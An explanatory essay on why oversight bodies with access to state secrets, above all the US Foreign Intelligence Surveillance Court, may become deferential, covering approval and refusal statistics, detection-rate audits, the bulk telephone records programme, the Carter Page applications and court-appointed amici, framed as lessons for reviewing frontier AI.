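# How oversight bodies with access to secrets stay independent, and what this means for reviewing frontier AI

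## What oversight with access to secrets is, and why it can become deferential

Most democracies have set up bodies to check the work their governments do in secret. An oversight body is a court, commission, board or panel that reviews people's conduct from outside their chain of command. The ones that matter for secret work have classified access, meaning legal permission to read material that the state keeps from nearly everyone else.

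Many of these bodies grew out of scandal. In 1975 investigators in the US Congress and the White House found that the CIA had spied on Vietnam War protesters at home, against its own charter, and that the FBI had harassed antiwar and civil rights activists. The National Security Agency had been reading Americans' international cables. Loch Johnson, who worked for the Senate inquiry, recounts this in his preface to Bozhinovski, Chambart and colleagues' *Intelligence Oversight in the Euro-Atlantic Area* and dates serious intelligence accountability in the United States from that year. Elected politicians often lack the time, expertise and independence to do all the checking themselves, according to the foreword to Born and Wills's *Overseeing Intelligence Services* (2012), so states added specialist bodies. Governments have now begun to try a similar arrangement for frontier AI models, the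 general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time.

Oversight bodies with access to secrets often approve almost everything that comes before them, which is sometimes fine but sometimes means that nobody is really checking.

### Who hands out the clearances

A security clearance is an official decision, usually made after a background check, that a person can be trusted with secrets. Whoever makes that decision has some say over who becomes an overseer.

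Judges often avoid this problem. The human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR) compared national rules in its *Urgent Note on Judges and Prosecutors' Access to Classified Information* (2024) and found three models. In the most common model, judges may read secret files by virtue of their office. For instance, US federal judges nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate need no clearance, although their law clerks do. In the second model, only judges who handle secret cases are cleared. In Hungary, the National Security Agency checks judges who authorize intelligence gathering before they start and again every five years. In the third model, used in France and Italy, judges see only what the authorities have agreed to declassify.

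Members and staff of oversight commissions generally need a clearance, and the services they will inspect typically do the vetting. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2021) describe one result in *Effective Oversight of Large-Scale Surveillance Activities*. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees the use of surveillance powers, chose a human rights professional as its head of investigations, but he never got his clearance, reportedly because of his "previous work and associations". Oversight bodies arguably most need people who have spent years contesting the state's claims, but security services are also most likely to turn those people down. Murray and colleagues suggest letting a tribunal review such refusals.

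If members of an oversight body need a security clearance, whoever can withdraw it can remove them without formally dismissing them. Judges on Slovakia's former Special Court, which handled corruption and organized crime, needed a certificate from the National Security Agency and lost their seats on that court if they stopped meeting the vetting criteria. In *Fruni v. Slovakia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this arrangement because it saw no sign that the agency had ever withdrawn a certificate, and because a judge could have appealed a withdrawal. In 2019, however, Slovakia's Constitutional Court struck down a later scheme of background checks on judges. ODIHR advises against letting any executive body decide whether judges get clearance. If a state insists on clearances, ODIHR recommends that an independent body make the decision.

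### Before the act or after it

Oversight bodies can review an action before or after it happens. In prior authorization, officials need the body's approval before they act. In after-the-fact review, the body inspects what officials have already done.

Belgium divides oversight between two bodies. When its intelligence services want to use the most intrusive methods, they apply to a commission of three security-cleared magistrates whose advice is binding. A separate Standing Committee inspects the services' past conduct for legality and effectiveness and reports to parliament, according to *Brief overview of intelligence and security oversight bodies in certain countries*, a guide by Norway's oversight committee, EOS-utvalget.

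Prior authorization can prevent irreversible harm, but the reviewer sees only a plan written by the people who want to carry it out. An inspector who arrives afterwards can compare the plan with what happened. Some countries, including Britain, give both jobs to one body, which critics quoted by Murray and colleagues call marking your own homework. An inspector who finds an abuse may also be finding that a colleague should have refused to authorize it. British overseers answered that doing both jobs lets them see every application instead of a sample, and use what they learn on inspections to ask better questions before authorizing. Both sides seem right, which is probably why Murray and colleagues leave open whether it is enough to separate the two jobs within one body.

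### Deference is not agreement

Deference means accepting the judgement of the body under review without testing it enough to find its errors. A reviewer who reads sound requests carefully and approves them all has not deferred, however many there are.

Review that works well may even produce long runs of approvals. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, has said that judicial authorization deters unmeritorious applications when it works properly, in a passage quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' 2016 judgment *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*. Officials who know that the judge will read the file don't submit their weak requests. Approval statistics alone are therefore weak evidence of whether a reviewer is deferential. Judging that requires finding out what would have happened to a bad request.

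Outsiders can rarely find that out, but data from Utah show a similar process in unusual detail. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 applications for police warrants filed through the state's electronic system over three years. Judges eventually approved 98% of them, and over 93% at the first attempt. Those rates could still reflect agreement, since police officers gain nothing from filing requests that will fail. The review times are harder to explain that way. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds. After allowing for length and complexity, the paper concluded that judges had not read many of the approved warrants carefully, or had not read them in full. It also found cases in a random subsample where review had clearly failed.

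These are ordinary police searches with no state secrets involved, so the numbers do not apply to a court that reviews spying, though most of the mechanisms probably do.

### Why reviewers defer

The most obvious cause of deference is that the reviewer hears only one side. Lawyers call such a proceeding ex parte, and a warrant hearing more or less has to be one, because warning the suspect would defeat the search. An official explains why the measure is necessary and what might go wrong without it, but nobody explains what harm the measure itself might do. Murray and colleagues use the terms "capture" and "case hardening" for what happens when overseers deal only with security officials and gradually come to identify with them. Some judges in Virginia in the 1970s had become so deferential that they thought a magistrate should generally issue the warrant, because the police know the facts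 best. Several countries now bring in security-cleared lawyers, known as special advocates, to argue the missing side.

Even a suspicious reviewer can test only what is in the file, which the applicant writes. Police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot Breonna Taylor in her home in 2020 during a raid that a judge had approved in advance. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, later investigations showed that officers had lied under oath to get the warrant, and the judge reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes. With more time, the judge might have noticed how thin the evidence was that the raid needed to be a surprise, but would not necessarily have caught a consistent lie. To catch one, a reviewer needs a way to get facts independently of the applicant, and oversight bodies differ greatly in how much of this access they have. Denmark's board can demand any relevant information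 from the services and has direct access to their systems, while EOS-utvalget notes that France's commission cannot see what the French services obtained from abroad. In a one-sided hearing, the applicant often has a duty of candour, an obligation to disclose facts that hurt the application, but this helps only as far as the applicant honours it.

Applicants and reviewers also deal with each other repeatedly. A judge may see the same officer several times in a week, and both build reputations. This can make review stricter, since the judge may read requests more closely if the officer is known for sloppy ones. But a judge reads a trusted officer's requests more quickly, and may hesitate to refuse them because of how that would affect the relationship. The effect should be stronger for a body that oversees only one or two agencies, since it keeps dealing with the same people.

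Fear of blame can also make reviewers deferential. If a reviewer refuses a surveillance request and an attack follows, everyone in government will know who refused it. If the reviewer wrongly approves a request, the target will most likely never find out. Murray and colleagues expect a body without deep expertise to "err on the side of caution" under this pressure, which here means approving the request. Reviewers with no ill will toward anyone's rights can still do this because they don't want to be responsible for a disaster.

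Reviewers also can't learn from mistakes they never discover. In ordinary courts, appeals, newspapers and complaints from losing parties help expose mistakes. Police warrants get less of this scrutiny than one might expect. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in three US states, which de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, defendants tried to have physical evidence thrown out in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. Judges seldom hear whether the search they approved found anything. Reviewers of secret surveillance get even less feedback because the surveillance may never lead to a trial, so they can go on for years with a mistaken idea of what a good request looks like.

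Oversight can also become deferential when overseers come from the body under review or hope to work there next. Someone who spent a career in an intelligence service brings useful knowledge but also the service's assumptions, and someone who wants a job there has a reason not to make enemies. To limit this risk, Belgium bars employees of the police and intelligence services from its Standing Committee. The case for such rules is based more on plausible reasoning than on measured effects, though, and a strict ban loses expertise. Clearance refusals like the British one tilt membership toward insiders by keeping out people with the opposite background.

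Members who depend on someone for their seats have a more direct reason to be agreeable. An official who can dismiss members, or decline to reappoint them, can influence them without using that power, because they can work out which decisions would be unwelcome. The prime minister appoints Britain's surveillance commissioners for terms of only three years, although senior judges must join in recommending them. Elections can create similar pressure, but de Figueiredo and colleagues doubt that they matter much for warrants, which voters hardly notice.

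Finally, a reviewer may not understand the subject. Bulk surveillance depends on search terms and filters that analysts change as an operation proceeds, and a judge who cannot tell what a given filter will collect has to take the agency's word that the intrusion is small. The Venice Commission held that a monitoring body is not a real safeguard until it can make a "reasonably informed 'second assessment'". Teaching reviewers what they need to know contributes to other causes of deference, because the people best placed to explain an agency's methods usually work there.

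Deadlines make this worse. A judge with only a few minutes relies on quick cues, such as the officer's reputation or a familiar-looking form. Earlier research that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite found that judges facing deadlines decide faster and appear to make more mistakes. Another researcher confirmed that they decide faster but found mixed results on mistakes.

### What the European Court of Human Rights tests

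European law has a standard test for whether a body is independent. It comes from *Campbell and Fell v. the United Kingdom* (1984), in which the European Court of Human Rights said that it looks at:

- how the members get their appointments,
- how long their terms last,
- what guarantees protect them against outside pressure, and
- whether the body presents an appearance of independence.

An oversight body must be separate from the executive in both its structure and how it works. A law requiring independence is not enough, as *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2017), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), points out.

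The Court applied these ideas to surveillance in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), which FRA quotes at length under *Features of oversight bodies*. The Court noted that it had previously accepted oversight by bodies of parliamentarians from both majority and opposition, and by people qualified to be judges and appointed by parliament or a prime minister. It had rejected oversight by an interior minister who was involved in ordering the surveillance. Russia relied on prosecutors. The Court doubted their independence because the Prosecutor General could appoint and dismiss them, and because their offices approved requests for interception in criminal cases and then supervised how investigators carried out the interception.

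The independence test is a good measure of how members are appointed and how secure their positions are, but a much weaker measure of what they do there. No part of it measures how many defective requests a body catches. A commissioner with a long, protected term may still hear only one side, read a file written by the party requesting approval, and lack the knowledge to question it. The Court addresses some of these problems separately. It considers whether a body has enough powers and competence, and it has said that even national security cases need some form of adversarial proceedings. The Venice Commission also wanted judges to have the necessary expertise as well as independence, a point the applicants relied on in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*.

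Asking overseers whether they are independent reveals little. Nearly all those FRA interviewed said their institutions were, but critics from universities and civil society said such bodies were "only independent because they call themselves independent". FRA also observed that overseers who keep too far from the services end up independent but poorly informed.

### The questions for each case

The two questions to answer about any oversight body are therefore whether it could find out that it was being misled and whether it could refuse. Both are hard to observe directly, but the body's design gives clues, and we can look for them with the same six questions in a court, a board or a panel of AI testers.

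- **Who appoints and removes the members?** This includes whoever can let a term lapse, leave a seat empty or withdraw a clearance.
- **Who argues against the applicant?** It may be an outside lawyer, a sceptical member of staff, or nobody.
- **Who staffs the body?** Staff do most of the reading, so it matters where they come from, what they know and where they expect to work next.
- **Who controls the record?** A body that can search the files itself is in a different position from one that reads what it receives.
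- **What happens at the deadline?** If time runs out before the reviewer has decided, either the action waits or it goes ahead, and in the second case delay works as approval.
- **What does the body publish?** Outsiders can correct only the mistakes they can see, and a bare count of approvals shows them very few.

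## The US surveillance court's approval rate and what it can show

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is probably the oversight body most often called a rubber stamp. Congress created it in 1978, through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), to decide when US agencies may wiretap or search someone to gather intelligence. Between 1979 and 2012, agencies brought it 33,900 requests and its judges refused eleven, according to Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, an essay in the *Stanford Law Review*. The approval rate, meaning the share of final applications granted, was therefore 99.97%.

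The court's formal rules protect it well from the agencies it checks. The Chief Justice of the United States picks its eleven judges from the federal district courts, and each serves a single term of up to seven years, so none has a reappointment to seek. They keep their lifetime posts as federal judges, so the president can't dismiss them. But the Chief Justice decides alone, and Clarke notes that Republican presidents had first appointed most of the chosen judges to the federal bench. A special Court of Review sits above the court, and the Supreme Court sits above both, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a group that campaigns for privacy.

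The court also has its own full-time lawyers and clerks. But until 2009 it worked inside the headquarters of the Justice Department, which files the applications. It then moved to a secure space in the federal courthouse.

### How an application moves through the court

Judge Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, described the procedure to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2013. He enclosed the description again with his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*. One judge is on duty in Washington each week and handles most of the work, which goes like this:

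1. Justice Department lawyers send the court a draft at least seven days before they want a decision, except in emergencies. The draft is nearly final but lacks the signatures that the law requires from senior officials.
2. A staff attorney at the court checks the draft against the statute and often phones the government's lawyers with questions. The attorney then writes an analysis for the judge, listing any weaknesses and sometimes recommending a shorter period of surveillance or extra reporting.
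3. The duty judge reads both documents and forms a preliminary view. The judge may be ready to approve, or may want conditions, more information or a hearing.
4. The staff attorney tells the government which way the judge is leaning. The government can add facts, change the application, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it.
5. The judge rules on the signed final version and can rewrite the order before approving it. If the judge refuses, the court must give written reasons.

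At a hearing, the judge normally questions the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance. Nobody represents the target. The court keeps the staff analysis and the judge's notes, so a judge who later considers a renewal can see the previous judge's concerns.

Most of the argument happens before the government submits a final application, in secure phone calls between its lawyers and the court's, who talk every day. Through these calls, the court can stop a bad request without formally refusing it.

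The court works differently under Section 702 of the act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants. The judges have thirty days to review the government's general procedures. If they find a defect, they order the government to either correct it within thirty days or stop, whichever the government chooses.

### What officials counted, and when

For decades the published figures on the court's approvals came from the Attorney General, who counted only final applications. Reno (1999) reported in a letter to the court system that the judges had approved all 796 applications made in 1998 and changed none. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table compiled from such letters, shows no refusals before 2003.

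In some of the years with zero recorded refusals, the court still objected to applications. In 1997 it declined to approve one as written and invited the government to amend it. The government later asked to withdraw the case because it no longer mattered, and the official count for that year showed no refusals. In 2002 the judges approved two applications but made changes the government didn't want. The government appealed, treating the changes as partial refusals, and the Court of Review told the judges to grant the applications as submitted.

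Walton's October letter gave the first measure of what happened earlier in the process. From July to September 2013, 24.4% of the matters submitted to the court were substantively changed because of the court's questions or actions. These changes were to the information the government provided or the powers it received, and excluded corrections of typing errors. Walton warned that deciding whether a change is substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a judgement call. For the whole of 2013, the Justice Department's figures in EPIC's table show changes to 34 of 1,588 applications, or about 2%. The two measures cover slightly different things, but that doesn't fully explain such a wide gap.

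In 2015 the USA FREEDOM Act required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish its own annual figures. The office counts a refusal when the government drops a draft after hearing that the judge won't approve it, but the Justice Department doesn't, because the draft never became a final application.

The newest edition of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* covers 2025. In April 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) sent Congress the report's main surveillance figures alongside its own. The department counted 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. The government requested electronic surveillance in 250 of them, and the court approved all 250, changing the orders in eight. The Administrative Office counted 257 proposed applications. The court granted 157 as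 proposed, changed the orders in 82, refused 15 in part and refused three outright. The court therefore approved 100% of final applications for electronic surveillance, but granted only 61% of all proposed applications without changes. The two totals differ by three, which suggests that the three outright refusals were drafts the government abandoned.

The table below covers electronic surveillance and physical searches, and uses the Administrative Office's method throughout. Each figure for 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2024 is the sum of the relevant rows in the Administrative Office's report for that year. The 2016 figures combine EPIC's table with the number of outright refusals in emptywheel's *Confirmed* (2017), a post on a national security blog.

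| Year | Applications | Granted as proposed | Order changed | Refused in part | Refused in full | Changed or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,485 | 1,141 | 310 | 26 | 8 | 23% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 | 353 | 47 | 24 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 830 | 245 | 40 | 27 | 27% |
| 2019 | 863 | 586 | 224 | 37 | 16 | 32% |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 | 26% |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 | 39% |

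One of the 2024 applications was still undecided at the end of the year. EPIC's figures for 2020 to 2023 give shares between 25% and 32%. The Administrative Office's report for 2022, for example, lists 358 applications of all kinds, of which the court granted 249 as proposed and refused seven in full.

Applications fell by more than four fifths between 2016 and 2025. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law noted that the decline sped up in 2020 and again in 2021. Agencies may have become more selective about what they send to the court, or they may have needed it less, but the totals don't show which. When the 2017 figures came out, news outlets emphasized a record number of refusals. *Trump’s First Year Sees a Record Number of FISA “Denials”* (2018), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, cautioned that the raw numbers offered little insight on their own. Refusals did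 rise between 2016 and 2017, but comparing either year with the 1990s makes little sense because nobody was counting abandoned drafts then.

Even the newer figures probably understate how much the court's questions matter. If a staff attorney asks for more evidence and the government adds it to the application, the Administrative Office records no change unless the proposed order changes too.

A judge who changes an order may only be adding a reporting requirement or shortening the surveillance, rather than correcting a mistake. In 2012 the court changed 200 of the 212 orders the government sought for business records, according to EPIC. When judges change almost every order of one type, they are probably adding a standard condition.

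Some approvals also come with serious objections. In March 2026 the court let Section 702 collection continue for another year but objected to search filters that gave analysts access to Americans' communications without the sign-off and records the law requires. This account comes from press reports collected in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, because the government missed its 13 September legal deadline to publish the ruling or a summary. An annual table would only count this ruling, without describing the objection.

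The court can also refuse requests. In January 2025 it rejected the proposed use of a surveillance technique because it did not meet the statute's requirements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) announced the decision when it released the opinion that July.

### The comparison with criminal wiretaps

Federal and state judges also decide, in one-sided hearings, whether police may wiretap criminal suspects. Clarke counts 50,419 such requests between 1968 and 2012, of which judges approved 99.93%. Walton pointed out that between 2008 and 2012 judges turned down five of 13,593 requests.

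A post on emptywheel compared the surveillance court's figures for 2016, the first full year of the new reporting, with that year's wiretap report. The surveillance court refused eight of 1,485 applications outright, about 0.5%, while ordinary judges refused two of 3,170, about 0.06%. The post concluded that the surveillance court was less of a rubber stamp than the ordinary courts.

The eight refusals in this comparison may include drafts that the government dropped after a warning, while the wiretap figures probably leave such drafts out. Comparing only final applications would be fairer. EPIC's table allows that for 2008 to 2012, when the surveillance court refused three of 8,387 applications in whole or in part, or 0.04%. The five refused wiretaps out of 13,593 also come to 0.04%. The refusal rates are about the same by this measure, so most of the eightfold difference in 2016 may come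 from different counting rules.

Other one-sided proceedings have high approval rates too. In the year to September 2008, judges approved 760 of 763 requests to search a place and notify the owner later. Connecticut judges granted 90% of one-sided requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases between 2009 and 2013, and the US patent office has granted 92% of requests to re-examine a patent since 1981. Clarke admits the last two are looser comparisons, because the other side can get a hearing later.

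Even so, a police officer who wants to use a recording at trial knows that a defence lawyer may read the application. This gives the officer a reason to be careful that an intelligence officer mostly lacks. Criminal courts could therefore receive a higher share of sound applications than the surveillance court, even if both have the same approval rate.

### Rubber stamp or careful applicants

Critics have long taken the approval rate as evidence that the court doesn't do its job. Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate committee in 2013 that the rate raised a "serious question" about whether the court was performing the function Congress intended. Theodore Ruger, who studied Chief Justice Rehnquist's appointments to the court, wrote in 2007 that the government had no comparable success rate in any other American court. Clarke quotes both but disagrees with the critics'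 inference.

His argument starts from ordinary lawsuits. When both sides can predict who will win, they usually settle, so the cases that reach a judge are disproportionately the uncertain ones. An agency that wants a surveillance order has nobody to settle with and gets either the order or nothing, so it applies only when it expects to win. As a result, judges approve almost all the applications they see.

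This works only if applying is burdensome and the applicants know the standard. Both conditions seem to hold. Applications take up the time of lawyers and intelligence experts, who don't want to lose an argument before judges they will soon face again. After 33,900 requests, the government also has a good idea of what passes. When it is unsure, the court tells it in advance which way the judge is leaning. Clarke thinks this advance notice explains why the approval rate is so close to 100%. Without it, officials might sensibly file requests with an 80% chance of success, and enough of those would lower the rate.

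The wiretap figures count against Ruger's claim, at least if the comparison is with other one-sided hearings. They also make it hard to blame the Chief Justice's choice of judges for the approval rate, since a much more politically mixed group of judges approves wiretaps just as often. James Carr, a former judge of the court, has suggested instead that the rate is high because the law sets a low bar for approval. Clarke's reasoning casts doubt on that too, because if the bar dropped, agencies would send weaker requests and the approval rate would end up roughly where it was.

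On Clarke's account, refusals should also occur mainly where the government can't tell what the court will accept. The court's refusal of the unusual technique in January 2025 fits this prediction, and so do three episodes in the Administrative Office's report for 2017. In each, the court said it was considering appointing an amicus, an outside lawyer, to address a new legal question, and the government then dropped or changed its request. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that officials adjust to the scrutiny they expect.

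Clarke is right that the approval rate alone doesn't show that the court is a rubber stamp, though it doesn't show that the court is strict either, and he never says it does. Agencies facing a lax court would learn its standard and send requests that meet it, so the judges would still approve nearly everything. Clarke also considers the secrecy and one-sided hearings reasonable grounds for concern.

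Self-selection also won't remove an application that looks strong because its author left something out. Officials have no reason to hold it back, and some may not know that anything is missing. The applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, had this problem.

### Two invented courts with the same approval rate

An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose that two courts each receive 1,000 draft applications and that 100 of those drafts are unlawful.

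In court A, staff ask hard questions and the government withdraws 80 of the unlawful drafts. The judge receives the other 920 and refuses five, all unlawful. In court B, staff ask no questions and the government withdraws nothing, so the judge receives all 1,000 and also refuses five unlawful ones.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful drafts | 100 | 100 |
| Withdrawn after questions | 80 | 0 |
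| Final applications | 920 | 1,000 |
| Refused by the judge | 5 | 5 |
| Approval rate | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Unlawful requests approved | 15 | 95 |
| Detection rate | 85% | 5% |

The detection rate is the share of defective applications that a body catches, whether by refusing them, changing them or getting the applicant to withdraw them. Court A catches 85 of 100 and court B catches five. Someone who saw only the approval rates would think the two courts were equally effective.

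The Administrative Office's method would distinguish court A from court B. It would count A's withdrawn drafts as refusals, so A would have refused 85 of 1,000 requests and B only five. But a third court, C, might have staff who are too strict about formatting. The government withdraws 80 drafts there too, but these are lawful requests that weren't worth the paperwork, and the judge refuses five unlawful ones. Court C would publish the same figures as court A while approving 95 unlawful requests, as many as court B.

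Outsiders therefore need the detection rate, which even the fuller counts published since 2015 don't include. But the detection rate can be misleading on its own. A court known for being strict might receive only five unlawful drafts, all of them subtle, and miss three. Its detection rate would be 40%, much worse than court A's, even though it would approve very few unlawful requests. A fair comparison also needs the share of approved requests that were unlawful, which is 1.6% in court A and 9.5% in court B.

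### An audit that could find the detection rate

Calculating the detection rate requires knowing how many defective applications the court caught and how many defective ones it approved. The first number is partly in the court's files, although someone would have to judge whether each withdrawn or changed draft was defective. The second isn't in the files, because a defective application that was approved looks the same as a sound one. Auditors need the agency's records to find it.

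Auditors could take a random sample of approved applications and check every factual statement against the agency's files. They would also search those files for facts the application should have included but omitted. A judge who had no part in the original decision would then read a corrected version of each application and decide whether it met the legal standard. This would distinguish minor errors, such as a wrong date, from errors that led the court to grant an order it should have refused. Auditors would do the same with a sample of withdrawn and changed drafts, then use the results from each sample to estimate totals for the full group it came from.

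The samples wouldn't have to be large. In the invented example, checking 100 approved applications from each court would turn up one or two unlawful ones in court A and nine or ten in court B. The real court now receives a few hundred applications a year, so an audit could cover a good share of them.

Inspectors already audit a later stage of surveillance. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had followed the rules in 98.6% of its searches for Americans' communications in Section 702 data in the year to April 2025, according to IBTimes UK. A government fact sheet from March 2026 gave a rate of 98.9%. Eight days before the date on that fact sheet, the court ruled on the search filters, reportedly holding that an analyst who narrows the results to one American's messages is searching for that person. If the FBI hadn't been logging such uses as searches, a compliance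 rate based on logged searches would have missed them. An audit of applications could also miss relevant cases if the agency decided which files the auditors saw.

Another method would be to plant errors. With the presiding judge's agreement, inspectors could slip a few defective applications into the court's workload, much as security testers carry fake weapons through airports, and see what share the court caught. Someone would have to stop any test application the court approved before an agency acted on it, and the planted errors might be easier to spot than those that officials make by accident or hide.

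## One-sided hearings in the US surveillance court and the outside lawyers added since 2015

The surveillance court's two best-known failures happened in hearings where only the government spoke. For seven years, its judges renewed orders for bulk telephone records based on a reading of the law that an appeals court later rejected. In 2016 and 2017, they approved four applications to monitor Carter Page that left out facts the judges needed. Since 2015, the court has been able to call in outside lawyers, which helps with mistakes about the law much more than with missing facts.

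### Seven years of telephone records

In May 2006 the court began ordering telephone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) records of their customers' calls in bulk, every day. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. It argued that the entire collection was relevant because analysts needed all of it to trace contacts they didn't yet know about. Each order lasted about ninety days, and by August 2013 fourteen judges had approved the programme 34 times, by the government's count.

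The orders allowed NSA analysts to search only for numbers they had reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had also been comparing each day's new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The judge, Reggie Walton, found that the government had been misdescribing the programme since 2006. He said the programme's privacy rules had been "so frequently and systemically violated" that they had never worked. From March 2009 he made the NSA get the court's approval for each number before searching, unless someone's life was in immediate danger. The court kept that restriction for about six months.

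So the court could restrict the programme once it knew about the problem. But it found out only after nearly three years and roughly ten renewals, when the government's own lawyers told it.

The legal question got even less testing. The court did not write a full opinion on why Section 215 allowed bulk collection until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders to the press. Earlier judges could draw on a colleague's long 2004 opinion about a similar programme for internet records, and on Walton's 2008 opinion on a narrower point about telephone records. But nobody had the job of arguing to the court that "relevant" records couldn't mean all records.

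The leak let the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sue, because it could now show that the NSA was collecting the ACLU's call records. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), three judges of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, heard both sides and held that Section 215 had never authorized the programme. They reasoned that records had to be relevant to a particular investigation, but the government was collecting everything in case some of it became useful later. They didn't decide whether the programme also violated the Constitution.

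The open-court rulings suggest but do not prove that the surveillance court would have got this right if it had heard the other side, because open courts also disagreed with one another. In December 2013 two federal trial judges, who had both heard opposing lawyers, ruled opposite ways eleven days apart. Richard Leon in Washington thought the programme was probably unconstitutional, while William Pauley in New York upheld it and dismissed the ACLU's case, a decision the Second Circuit later reversed. In June 2015 a surveillance court judge, Michael Mosman, considered the Second Circuit's reasoning and rejected it. The contested hearings did, however, allow lawyers to make the opposing arguments in public. Congress, which had been debating the programme since the leak, ended bulk collection that June in the USA FREEDOM Act.

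### What the FBI left out about Carter Page

The law was settled in the Page case, but the surveillance applications contained factual errors. The FBI suspected that Page, who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, was working with Russia. The court approved surveillance of him in October 2016 and renewed it in January, April and June 2017. A different judge signed each time. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, later compared the applications with the FBI's files. His *Review of Four FISA Applications and Other Aspects of the FBI's Crossfire Hurricane Investigation* (2019) found seventeen significant errors and omissions, seven of them in the first application.

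The application omitted that another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, and that he had told that agency about some of the Russian contacts the FBI now presented as suspicious. The FBI also relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research a law firm for the Democrats was funding, and overstated how well earlier evidence had confirmed his work. Steele had reported that Trump's campaign manager, Paul Manafort, used Page as a go-between with Russia. The application didn't mention that Page had told an FBI informant he had never met Manafort. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that conflicted with parts of the reports. The next two applications described this source as truthful and cooperative without explaining the conflict.

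No judge could have spotted these problems by reading more carefully, because the missing facts were in files the court never saw. Asking questions might not have helped much either. When a Justice Department lawyer asked an FBI agent about Page's relationship with the other agency before the first application, the agent replied that it was old and not relevant. In June 2017, when an FBI supervisor wanted a definite answer, FBI lawyer Kevin Clinesmith altered an email to describe Page as "not a source". Clinesmith pleaded guilty in 2020.

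The inspector general found no evidence that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two orders had lacked a sufficient factual basis. The government owed the court a duty of candour in all four applications.

Horowitz then checked whether other applications had similar problems. For each application, FBI agents must keep a "Woods file" of documents supporting every factual statement in the application. His office chose 29 applications from eight FBI field offices, all for monitoring Americans. According to his March 2020 memorandum to the FBI, the bureau couldn't find the Woods files for four of them. The other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or statements without enough support, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in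 the worst one.

The final report, *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedure in the 29 applications. Many of these were gaps in the paperwork, and the FBI later found the supporting documents elsewhere. The Justice Department and the FBI reported 209 actual errors to the court and considered four of them material, or important enough to matter to a judge. The FBI also found that Woods files were missing or incomplete for around 180 of more than 7,000 applications approved since 2015.

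The FBI clearly wasn't following its own procedure, but the Justice Department told the court in 2020 that the errors it had found didn't undermine the legal basis for any of the surveillance. The department was the applicant, however, so it was judging its own work. The sample was also small. If one order in ten had been wrongly granted, a random sample of 29 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them, and Horowitz's sample wasn't random.

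A Woods file also can't reveal an omission. It shows whether a document supports what the FBI wrote, so an application could pass every check and still leave out that the target had been helping another agency. Someone would have to search the rest of the FBI's files to find the omission.

### Who the outside lawyers are

Congress had given the court a source of outside argument before anyone applied to monitor Page. The USA FREEDOM Act requires the presiding judges of the surveillance court and its Court of Review to name at least five people whom either court can appoint as an amicus. Candidates can be experts in privacy, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field.

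The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists lawyers and technical specialists. The first, designated in November 2015, included Laura Donohue, the law professor who had questioned the court's approval rate before the Senate, and Amy Jeffress and Marc Zwillinger, both lawyers in private practice. The court added computer security and digital forensics experts in 2018 and 2021, and expanded the list again in February 2026. Everyone on the list must be eligible for a security clearance, so the executive branch has some influence over who can argue against it.

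The court must appoint an amicus when it thinks an application "presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016) quotes this rule. The court can also appoint one in any other case where it thinks that would help. No amicus took part in the Page applications. They probably didn't meet the mandatory test, since they used familiar legal standards and were unusual mainly because of who Page was.

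An amicus may argue for privacy and civil liberties, or explain a technology to the judge. The amicus can read the application, precedents and anything else the court considers relevant, but has no right to search the FBI's files and can't talk to the target. So even a suspicious amicus starts with the same incomplete file as the judge. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants stronger limits on surveillance, argues that amici don't get full access to the relevant information and that the court still leaves them out of too many important cases.

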